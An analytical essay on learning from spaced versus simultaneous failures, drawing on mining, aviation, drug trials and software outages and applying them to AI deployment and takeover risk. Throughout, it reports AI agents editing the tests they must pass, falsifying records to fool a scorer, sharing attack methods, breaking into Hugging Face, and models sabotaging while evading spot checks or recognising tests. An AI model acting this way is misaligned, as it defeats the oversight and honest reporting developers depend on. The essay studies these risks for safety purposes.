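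Lessons lose value when the system changes. Haunschild and Sullivan found that their model of airline safety fitted best when it gave less weight to older accidents. AI changes much faster. In early 2026, a typical case of cheating involved one agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass. By July, more than a thousand agents were sharing methods on a message board. A developer could have spent those months working to stop agents from editing tests, succeeded completely, and still been unprepared for the message board.

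### Does a large failure teach more than small ones?

If organisations ignore small failures, they might learn more from a large one. Three statistical studies are relevant to this, and their results do not all agree.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 rocket launches, 426 of which failed, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. The researchers estimated that after one year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, over half the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, while about 12% of the knowledge from a success would remain after two.

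Madsen and Desai also found that the size of a failure mattered, and that organisations learned poorly from small failures and near misses. This is some of the better evidence that organisations learn more from big failures. But a failed launch is very easy to recognise and usually leaves an organisation months to investigate before its next attempt. Failures in software running at thousands of companies are harder to recognise and leave less time to investigate.

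Coal mining allows a more direct comparison. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, analysed US accidents from 1983 to 2006, a period with 938 fatal accidents in a sample of 20,864 mines. BYU, Madsen's university, gives the main results:

| Earlier accident | Change in a mine's risk of a fatal accident | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, at the same mine | about 85% lower | two years, then fades away by about year five |
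| Minor, at the same mine | 7% lower | one year |
| Fatal, at another US mine | 2.5–3% lower | several years |

A fatal accident reduced a mine's later risk much more than a minor accident did, but mines have many more minor accidents. If their effects multiply, 26 minor accidents in a year would reduce the risk by as much as one fatal accident. Madsen advises mines to learn more from minor accidents, and investigators to focus less on punishing people.

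The 85% figure is less certain than it looks. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so if these mines were otherwise average, we would expect only seven or eight repeats within two years among the 938 cases. The estimate would then depend on about six accidents that did not happen. The evidence would be stronger if the mines were larger or more dangerous than average, because we would expect more repeats.

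The small effect on other mines prevents more fatal accidents than the large effect at the mine itself. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so reducing the risk everywhere by 2.5% prevents about one a year. Reducing one average mine's risk by 85% for two years prevents about 0.007 accidents. Even if that mine was ten times as dangerous as average, most of the benefit went to miners elsewhere. The same should hold for AI, where companies that have not failed yet have the most to gain from a failure report.

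Madsen expected mines to learn from disasters but was surprised by how soon they forgot. One likely reason is that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year, taking their memories with them.

Haunschild and Sullivan examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. Airlines averaged 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's past events went with 1.66 fewer per 100,000 departures. Variety within single events went with a reduction about half as large.

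In one of their interviews, an airline executive explained how variety among accidents can help an organisation learn. In two accidents some months apart, one of the airline's pilots took off without removing ice from the aircraft, and its mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying to leave on time. If both had involved ice, the airline would probably have blamed the pilots.

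Repeated errors of one type made that type rarer only when each accident had a single cause, which is more troubling for the case for spreading failures out. The categories were very broad, though. "Pilot error" covers many different flaws, so an airline might repair one of them perfectly and still have pilot errors the next year. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people fix a specific defect, such as a bad latch, and more about how well they improve a whole area of work.

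Across all airlines, those whose past accidents were more severe went on to have more accidents and incidents, perhaps because they were less safe to begin with. But among airlines with few types of aircraft, which learned most from variety, those whose past accidents were more severe had fewer later ones. The effects of variety and experience are also hard to separate, because airlines with more past events had also seen a wider range of causes (the correlation was 0.82).

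All three studies examine failures that happened at different times. They compare large failures with small ones, or varied causes with repeated ones. None compares a hundred simultaneous failures with a hundred spread over two years, so they cannot directly show whether organisations learn more when failures are spread out.

### A disaster nobody can ignore

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for disasters that are sudden, rare and harmful, and that the public learns of at about the same time as policymakers. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland describes how they can end a political stalemate. Congress had argued about a law on oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed one in August 1990.

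This suggests a serious objection to spreading harm out. Scattered failures might each get a brief investigation and a small repair, while a simultaneous disaster forces governments to change the rules for a whole industry. The explosion that killed 78 coal miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in November 1968 led to a much stricter federal safety law the next year. More than 200 other American coal miners died in 1968, mostly in smaller accidents that prompted no such law. The new law also provided compensation for black lung, a disease that had been killing miners slowly for generations. Coal-mining deaths fell from more than 200 a year in the late 1960s to about 140 in the mid-1970s. If the law caused even half of that fall, it saved more lives within three years than the explosion took.

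The objection is easiest to assess using the accounting update, where the simultaneous deletions harmed a hundred companies and the weekly ones harmed four. The simultaneous version would be better overall only if the reaction to it prevented at least 96 more failures from other flaws than the reaction to four scattered losses would. That could happen if the disaster led to new rules for all AI agents, but it is unlikely if the developer only fixes the handling of blank dates, which it would have done anyway after the first loss.

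A single disaster also offers only one set of causes to study. Haunschild and Sullivan's results suggest that people learn more from varied failures. A hundred copies of the same failure would still help investigators pin down that flaw, but whatever they learned would come too late for the people already harmed.

Governments can also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster because they are in a hurry. After a TWA airliner exploded off New York in July 1996, killing 230 people, many officials suspected a bomb, and Congress tightened aviation security that autumn. Investigators eventually attributed the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank. In later work, Birkland argued that authorities often write "lessons learned" reports mainly to show that they have done something, with little evidence that anyone has learned the lessons.

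The strongest cases for both sides may be compatible. People learn best from a failure that is large enough to get their attention but small compared with the harm still to come. One airliner crash often meets both conditions, because it kills enough people to make headlines and leaves the rest of the fleet intact. A simultaneous failure of every copy of an AI model would get attention, but it would not be small compared with the harm still to come. The objection is stronger if small AI failures go unnoticed, because spreading them out then achieves very little, though it would still be better to start noticing them than to wait for a disaster.

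### Will AI give another clear warning?

The attack on Hugging Face came close to this ideal. It injured nobody, attracted wide attention, and within days led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, argued in a personal capacity in August 2026 that the attack was a major warning and might be the last clear one.

Cotra argues from how quickly agents' behaviour had changed. Six months earlier they had been cheating in simple ways, and she felt that the attack was more than halfway from there to an AI takeover. She thought that within another six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. They could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. If the company handed more and more of its work to those models, the agents might gradually gain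 control of the company.

Cotra thinks the July agents were easy to catch because they were not trying very hard to hide from people, though they did falsify some of their records to fool an automated scorer. Agents that put the same effort into fooling human investigators could leave much less evidence, and companies might play down what they found. People would then be less likely to recognise a failure just as each failure became more dangerous.

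A less alarming reading of the same events is that the agents were trying extremely hard to complete their tasks, and shared messages or deceived the scorer because doing so helped. Such an agent has no obvious reason to continue a secret operation after its task ends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI also sees the problem as mostly prosaic, one that calls for better security, monitoring and incident response, and that the company is wrong. If the prosaic view is correct, agents will probably keep causing visible trouble, and developers will get more warnings.

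As with the MAX, the right fix depends on which explanation of the cause is correct. Better isolation would have stopped the July attack under either explanation, but it would be less reliable against agents that want to escape and have learned to hide it, just as a reminder to pilots was a poor substitute for repairing MCAS.

The capability part of Cotra's argument is more convincing than the prediction that clear warnings will stop. A large group has difficulty hiding because one careless member can expose the rest. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of leaving an obvious trace, at least one would almost certainly leave one. However, copies of one model might all hide in the same way. A trace is also useful only if somebody looks at it, and nobody at OpenAI did in July until the attack was over.

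Cotra's six months run until about the end of February 2027. If no incidents are reported over the winter, that could mean either that safeguards worked or that incidents were concealed. Searches of old records, like the one in which Anthropic found its January incident, would be better evidence, provided the agents had not altered the records first.

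## Can staged release restore the chance to learn?

Operators can deliberately create time between failures. In a staged release, they give a new product to a small group first and wait before giving it to anyone else. Any flaw may then show up before most people are exposed to it. European drug regulators, the security company CrowdStrike and the internet company Cloudflare all adopted stricter staging after exposing everyone at once had harmed people.

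### Six men received a new drug within about an hour

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, a drug that stimulates the immune system, in a private unit at a London hospital. Six received the drug and two salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given 10 minutes apart. Five of the six men given the drug developed a severe headache, typically about an hour after their infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

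Attarwala (2010) writes in *TGN1412*, a review of the trial, that the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Attarwala also writes that the first man was already ill when the sixth and last man received the drug. That is possible but uncertain, because the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion and the sixth man received the drug at about 9 a.m.

If the researchers had treated one man and waited a day, they would almost certainly have spared the other five. A two-hour wait might not have been enough, because by then the first man would probably have had a headache and back pain, which staff could have dismissed as minor. The men's blood pressure did not fall until about four hours after the infusion.

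The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the interval between volunteers in the trial. One expert had told the committee, however, that a dangerous immune reaction was unlikely but possible. The Society recommended that researchers leave a proper interval between participants and justify its length.

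CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to only one person. The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline in 2007 as a direct result of the London trial, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. It revised the guideline after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016.

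The European Medicines Agency's revised *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* recommends that one participant receive the drug before the rest of the group. Researchers then wait for reactions and review the data before treating anyone else. How long they wait depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain its effects are. In trials on healthy volunteers, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused is enough to stop dosing.

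### CrowdStrike staged its software but not its updates

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, one of its updates disabled 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the world's total (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). The company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received the update but did not repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

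CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes to a flaw that was nearly five months old. A version of the software from February expected 21 pieces of information about certain activity on the computer but received only 20. Four updates in March and April worked normally because none of them made the software examine the 21st item. An update in July did, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing item.

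CrowdStrike had released the February software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this could reveal the flaw, because nothing had triggered it yet. The updates that could trigger it were not released in stages, because they were meant to respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

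The company now stages these updates too. Each goes to a small test group and then to larger and larger ones, and engineers collect data before each step. If 1% of the affected machines had received the July update first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft requires other security companies in its partner programme for antivirus makers to release security updates gradually and monitor the effects, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

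### Cloudflare had two outages in 17 days

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise bots, making the file larger than the software could handle (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network, and the software that routes traffic failed. Most traffic took about three hours to return to normal.

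A staged release protects people only if the first group's failures stay within that group. Engineers had been introducing the database change gradually, but every five minutes the system produced a new file from a part of the database that might or might not have the change, and sent it to the whole network. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made the problem more confusing, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

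Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 5 December its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers against a severe flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. During the release, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

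After the November outage, Cloudflare told customers that it would stop single updates from causing such widespread damage. It believed the planned safeguards would have helped in the December outage, but they were not ready. The 17 days between the outages were too short for the company to put what it had learned into practice.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, explains that the company already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, but applied changes to settings everywhere at once. By May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the planned work. It now introduces most internal changes to settings gradually and automatically reverses them if monitors detect a problem.

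### How likely is a small group to reveal a flaw?

Suppose a flaw would cause λ failures a week if everyone had the product. A group that accounts for a share f of all use tries it for w weeks. On average, the group will have fλw failures. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is exp(−fλw), so

chance of revealing the flaw = 1 − exp(−fλw)

With one failure a week across the whole fleet, a 1% group that uses the product for four weeks can expect 0.04 failures, and has about a 4% chance of revealing the flaw. A 10% group that uses it for ten weeks can expect one failure and has about a 63% chance. Flaws that cause more failures are much easier to catch:

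| Failures per week if everyone had the product | 1% group, 1 week | 1% group, 4 weeks | 10% group, 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | over 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% | over 99% |

A trial without failures can be weak evidence of safety. If a 1% group has no failures in four weeks, there could still be a flaw that would cause 75 failures a week after full release, because a flaw that frequent has a 5% chance of causing none in the group during the trial. A 10% group would need 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of catching a flaw that would cause one failure a week after full release.

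These figures also assume that people recognise every failure. If they recognise only one in ten, the 63% chance falls to under 10%.

The flaws that a small group is likely to miss are often ones that people can learn about after full release. Suppose a flaw takes four weeks to fix once somebody notices it. If it causes one failure a week after full release, about five failures will happen before the fix is in place, so even a perfect trial could prevent only about four. If it causes 1,000 failures a week, full release leads to about 4,000. A 1% group would probably reveal that flaw within a day or two, and would have only about 40 failures even if it kept using the product until the fix arrived.

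Staged release helps most when failures would otherwise come very fast. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update crashed computers almost as soon as they received it, so releasing it to a tiny group first would have revealed the fault. The experimental drug TGN1412 harmed all six men who received it, so giving it to one man first would have been enough to show the danger.

### What a trial group can miss

The formula fails when the trigger arrives only after the trial. No matter how long a developer tests an AI model on a small group, the trial will not reveal the flaw with blank dates if no blank dates appear. In the accounting example, the program's maker could have prevented most of the losses by sending its own update to a few customers first. It would not have needed to know about the AI model's flaw, but somebody would have had to notice the missing tables and connect them to the update.

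Some triggers can't be staged because no one releases them. Every computer reaches the same calendar date within a day, and a burst of solar radiation can reach many aircraft at once. Operators can still simulate such triggers in advance, but only if they think of them.

A small trial can also miss behaviour that depends on many copies interacting, such as AI agents spreading a method of attack to one another. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 possible pairs, but a 1% trial group has 12 agents and 66 pairs, fewer than one in 10,000 of the total. If the harmful behaviour starts when two particular agents interact, the trial is about a hundred times less likely to show it than the 1% share suggests. A developer could make the trial more likely to show it by giving the model to everyone in a few organisations instead of spreading the trial group across thousands. The agents would then interact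 more often, though the trial would still not show what happens when many more of them can interact.

The first group may also differ from everyone else. Cloudflare's December outage affected only customers who used an older version of its software together with a particular set of security rules. A trial group without such customers would have had no problems.

Finally, a trial can end before a fault causes visible harm. Attarwala recounts that 43 patients took fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, for two or four weeks in a pilot study, and doctors at first found no sign of liver damage. In a longer trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure in the 13th week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

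The pilot study followed the right order for staged release, with a small, short trial before a longer one. It failed because the harm took about three months to appear and the pilot lasted at most one month. By the time the first patient in the longer trial fell ill, the others had already taken enough of the drug to harm them, so stopping it came too late for seven of them. A larger pilot group would not have helped, because a trial has no chance of catching harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts, even if the formula gives a higher probability.

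The European guideline partly addresses this problem by recommending that researchers review the data from all earlier groups before giving a new group a higher dose, because a reaction may appear days after they judged a dose safe. This works if researchers raise doses slowly enough for late reactions to appear in the meantime.

### OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to selected customers first

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 to about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The government requested this limited release during a review of the model's cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", a departure from earlier releases (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to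 slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI planned to give many more people access within weeks and opposed making government previews a permanent requirement (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*).

Such a preview limits who can misuse a model while officials examine it, but it is a poor way to discover rare flaws. If the 20 partners used the model for three weeks at 0.1% of its later rate of use, the preview would have an even chance of revealing a flaw that would cause about 230 failures a week in full use, and a lower chance of revealing anything rarer. Trusted partners are also unlikely to try what criminals would try.

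A staged release to customers also doesn't limit what a developer does with its own copies. In July, while OpenAI was introducing GPT-5.6 Sol in stages, copies running without some of their usual safeguards in one of OpenAI's tests took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers could stage internal tests too, by running a few hundred agents and checking their records before launching tens of thousands. A small run might not have produced the message board, but it could have shown individual agents looking for ways onto the internet.

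Staging is better suited to ordinary product updates. A developer can send 1% of requests to a new version of a model and the rest to the old one. For a service like ChatGPT, with hundreds of millions of weekly users, that would still give millions of people the new version. But a trial helps only if the developer interprets users' reactions correctly. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it. If people enjoy flattery, a trial that measures their satisfaction can make the flaw look like an improvement.

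### Can testing take the place of harm?

A test can reveal a flaw before it harms even a small group. CrowdStrike could have found its flaw with one test that made the software examine the 21st item. It had run 12 automated test cases, but none of them made the software examine that item, and neither did its first four updates. CrowdStrike has since added tests that check every item.

Researchers also found a test that might have prevented the TGN1412 disaster. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) describes how they attached the drug to surfaces in various ways and exposed human white blood cells to it. The cells released large amounts of the signalling proteins that cause this kind of reaction. The experiments needed no volunteers, but the researchers devised them only after learning what to look for from the reactions of six men in the trial.

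AI has an advantage over drugs because developers can run a model millions of times without exposing anyone. But a model may behave well throughout a small test and still do something dangerous when it answers billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small sample.

For each test request, researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping someone make dangerous chemicals. This probability may be far too small for the behaviour to appear in the test. They then look at how the highest probability in the sample grows as they add requests, and extend that pattern to the number of requests the model will receive after release.

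Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a billion chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10 million chance. The highest risk grows a hundredfold when the number of requests grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of a million requests will have a one in ten chance. A developer who only counted bad answers would have seen none in the first 1,000 requests and might have concluded that the model was safe.

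The method therefore treats small probabilities as early signs of possible failures. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This greatly improves on counting failures, but a developer who tested 1,000 requests could forecast only up to a million. The developer also has to name the unwanted behaviour in advance and test requests that resemble those users will send. For example, a developer could not have predicted the deleted tables from a sample without blank dates.

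Developers also want examples of a rare behaviour so that they can work out what causes it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) measures how well different methods produce realistic examples, and how many times each method has to run the model. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat the simple approach of running the model until it has shown the behaviour enough times, then training a copy on those examples. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, collecting 100 examples this way would take about 100 million runs, which is expensive but far better than having the same 100 cases happen to customers.

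### What does waiting cost?

Waiting a day between volunteers adds little to the years a drug company spends developing a drug. Under the European guideline, researchers should not compromise safety for speed or convenience. Delay matters more when people are already in danger without the new product. TechInformed reports that the React flaw Cloudflare was trying to guard against had a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Customers who had to wait for protection remained open to attack.

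Suppose 10,000 companies use software with a known weakness, and attackers break into ten of them a day. The developer has a patch that would stop the attacks, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing the systems of every company that installs it. Releasing it to everyone at once therefore causes ten crashes on average. If a crash is as bad as a break-in, a trial is worth delaying the full release by at most a day.

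But if a bad patch starts causing crashes within an hour, an hour's trial with a few companies prevents nearly all of the expected crashes, and the delay leads to less than half a break-in on average. A week's trial would lead to 70 break-ins and prevent hardly any more crashes. If a crash is only a tenth as bad as a break-in, an hour's trial is still worthwhile, but a three-hour trial is not. Attackers can study a patch to find the weakness it repairs, which makes delay more dangerous for the companies that receive the patch last.

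A short trial would have been enough in both of the software cases. Cloudflare's automatic alerts came three minutes after the December change, which turned off an internal testing tool and was not urgent. Its engineers rushed that change even though they had staged an urgent one. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly. Gradual releases can also be frequent. In one week in 2026, the company started more than 50 staged releases of a single system.

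Operators face the same choice when they repair a flaw that is already causing harm. Staging the repair lengthens the loop time, but skipping the stages risks a new failure everywhere. Going back to an earlier version is often the best first step, because people have already used that version and know most of its faults. CrowdStrike withdrew its update, and Cloudflare ended the November outage by restoring an older file.

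Companies also have to decide who gets a release first. Cloudflare starts with non-paying customers, which protects its most important customers but puts more of the risk on people who may not know they are part of a trial. The men in the London trial had at least volunteered, although nobody had explicitly told them that only two of the eight would receive a placebo.

How burdensome it is to wait depends mainly on how soon a failure becomes visible. A developer can easily hold back an update for an hour, and perhaps a new model for a month. But Anthropic took about seven months to find the break-in that one of its models committed in January 2026. At that speed, many models would be outdated before a trial could catch such a failure, so better monitoring would help more than a longer wait.

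## When is there no second attempt?

After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike still had its engineers, its customers and a working product, so it could change how it released updates. Cloudflare and the European drug regulators could also try again. Some writers on AI fear a disaster after which nobody could try again.

### Three losses of very different sizes

When the accounting update destroys a hundred companies' tables in one afternoon, the companies lose the protection they would have had if one had failed first. But the developer can still study the deletions. It may find that the model mishandles blank addresses in the same way, and correct that fault before it harms anyone.

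A worse burst could also prevent developers from learning these lessons about other flaws. The model might delete the logs of its actions along with the tables, or the developer might go bankrupt before investigating. Other developers would then have to discover similar flaws through their own failures.

The chance to learn between failures is lost permanently only if nobody is left who can respond to later failures, whatever flaws cause them. Human extinction would have this effect, and so would a lasting loss of control over AI systems, because the survivors might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to change it.

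Recovery often depends on whether someone outside the failure can reach it. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed could not stay on long enough to download a fix, so technicians repaired them by hand. In November 1982, controllers sent new battery software to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and controllers never regained contact. The loss was permanent for Viking 1 because no technician could visit Mars, but engineers could apply the lesson to later spacecraft. A disaster is permanent for humanity only if nobody is left outside it to make repairs or apply the lesson.

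### Trial and error needs small errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to rules that permit a new technology only after its makers have shown that it will do no harm. People discover many dangers, and many safer methods, only through trial and error, so a society that forbids risky trials may become less safe. Wildavsky wanted people to take small risks and use what they learned to avoid larger ones.

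The book discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who thought trial and error unsuitable for nuclear power. He argued that it works only if the errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. A reactor accident could be enormous, and the cancers it caused might not appear for decades.

Learning from failures also requires that one failure not set off others. In *Antifragile* (2012), the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb contrasts plane crashes, which make later flights safer, with bank failures, which make other bank failures more likely. Banks owe one another money, and frightened customers may withdraw their savings from healthy banks too.

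People can still learn from failures that spread. After thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, Congress created deposit insurance, and bank runs became much rarer. The insurance came too late for people who had already lost their savings, but it protected later depositors.

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to existential risks, meaning risks of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that people have to act before such an outcome occurs, rather than wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience, because a single failure would leave no opportunity to learn.

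That is true of the catastrophe itself, but people can learn from lesser events with similar causes. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a direct communications link the following year. How much people can learn about an existential risk from a near miss depends on how closely the two resemble each other, and people who write about AI disagree most about that resemblance.

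### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave the argument its best-known form in 2022. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Much of the danger comes from having limited time and limited retries. Yudkowsky did not claim that alignment would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

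In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that if this process works for alignment, humanity probably survives, so research should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. One basic way it can fail is that problems stay hidden. For example, if developers reward a model for answers that people like, the model may learn to conceal its mistakes.

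Wentworth's argument is about where to look for danger and doesn't establish how likely the process is to fail. Some critics also object that it treats the process as either working or not, when feedback can vary in speed and accuracy. The earlier formula supports this objection, since even slow feedback or a mediocre fix prevents some failures. But partial success is worth much less if one failure is enough to end everything.

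Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how simultaneous AI failures could become permanent. Developers train AI systems by selecting those that perform well. A system seeking influence would also perform well, because performing well is a good way to gain it. Such systems would at first be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears.

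Christiano fears that if people deal with small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one that prompts a serious response. Meanwhile they hand over more and more work to automated systems, until they could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might set it off. The first systems to fail would put others in unfamiliar conditions, causing them to fail too.

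People can start rebuilding after an ordinary accident, but Christiano argues that after this one they would face powerful systems that still sought influence and that they probably could not get rid of.

The timing would also be worse than chance. In Christiano's scenario, the systems change their behaviour because people can no longer recover. A blank date, by contrast, is no more likely to appear when the developer's engineers are on holiday. The inability to recover could trigger every influence-seeking system at about the same time, even if the systems had never communicated.

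Christiano did not consider this the most likely future. In a comment on the post, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) tries to make Yudkowsky's phrase more precise. Carlsmith ties it to the moment when AIs first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. That could mean any of four things:

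- A single AI could take over without help from other AIs.
- A group of AIs could take over by coordinating.
- AIs that did not coordinate would disempower humanity if they all sought power within a short period.
- They would do so if they all sought power over a long period.

These situations differ greatly in how much time people have to learn. If AIs seek power separately over many years, people may notice the early cases and stop the rest. If they do so in the same week, people have little chance to learn from the first failures, even if the AIs never agreed on a plan. Carlsmith thinks developers should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, but finds the other situations harder to avoid if companies use highly capable agents throughout the economy.

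Carlsmith also points out that having no second attempt does not by itself make the first one likely to fail. People need a separate reason to expect failure, though Carlsmith thinks AI may provide one. But surviving the first critical try is not enough. With a 1% chance of permanent failure each month, humanity would have only about a 30% chance of getting through ten years.

### Do weaker systems teach enough?

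People will probably see weaker AI systems fail before any system can take over. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that the first critical try has to succeed but argued that people can still learn something about alignment beforehand. They can run experiments, and they may catch an AI trying to deceive them before it becomes good at deception.

Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complex project that succeeded on the first attempt because people had learned enough from similar situations where less was at stake. Two months before the landing, the Apollo 10 astronauts flew a lunar module to within about nine miles of the surface and came back.

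Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy that depends on this kind of learning. Even if developers cannot reliably avoid building misaligned models, they could prioritize catching and correcting them.

Claude Opus 4 was easy to catch in two tests that Anthropic (2025) describes in its pilot risk report on the model. In the first, a model has to complete an ordinary task and, secretly, a harmful one. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task. In the second, a model has to commit sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to do it at least once. Opus 4 was extremely bad at this too, although it was somewhat competent when it could easily tell monitored situations from unmonitored ones.

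The exception matters because the most important lessons may not carry over from weak systems to strong ones. If an AI would turn against people only when it had a real chance of winning, no weaker system could reveal this. Developers can set up a fake chance to take over, but a capable model may recognise it as a test. In 2025 Anthropic saw warning signs of this in two models newer than Opus 4, and expected that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of its assessments intentionally.

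The Apollo engineers did not have this problem. The Moon's gravity was the same for Apollo 10 as for the landing two months later.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response to Wentworth, explores whether developers could get round the difficulty by starting with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully improving it until it accepts correction everywhere. If that worked, people could still respond even after a mistake. The author nevertheless thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

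Some lessons should carry over to later models better than others. Closing an internet connection helps against an AI with any motive, at least until the AI finds another way out. A finding that a model has no wish to escape is much less certain to hold for its successor. If models improve only a little between failures, each lesson only has to hold for slightly more capable models. But agents went from editing their own tests to attacking another company in about six months, so the lessons may have to hold for much more capable ones.

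### Would one of many attempts give a model away?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The company argues that if such a model were misaligned, it would probably prevent the model from causing a catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that took harmful actions would probably make several attempts.
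2. Many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Anthropic would probably detect at least one.
4. It would then probably prevent the harm.

The argument for spreading failures out also applies to a model's own misbehaviour. Detecting one attempt helps prevent later ones only if enough time passes between them. Suppose a model will make 30 attempts unless it is stopped, and monitors have a 10% chance of detecting each one. They have a 96% chance of detecting at least one, whether the attempts take 30 weeks or an afternoon. If the attempts come weekly and the company needs a little over two weeks to stop the model, about 11 happen on average. If all 30 come in an afternoon, they all happen before the company can stop the model, even if monitors detect one.

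Suppose each attempt also has a 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 45% if they all come at once and about 20% if they come weekly. Even a 20% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. The argument therefore depends on early attempts being very unlikely to succeed, as well as on the time between attempts.

A model that runs as thousands of copies can make many attempts in a short time. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours.

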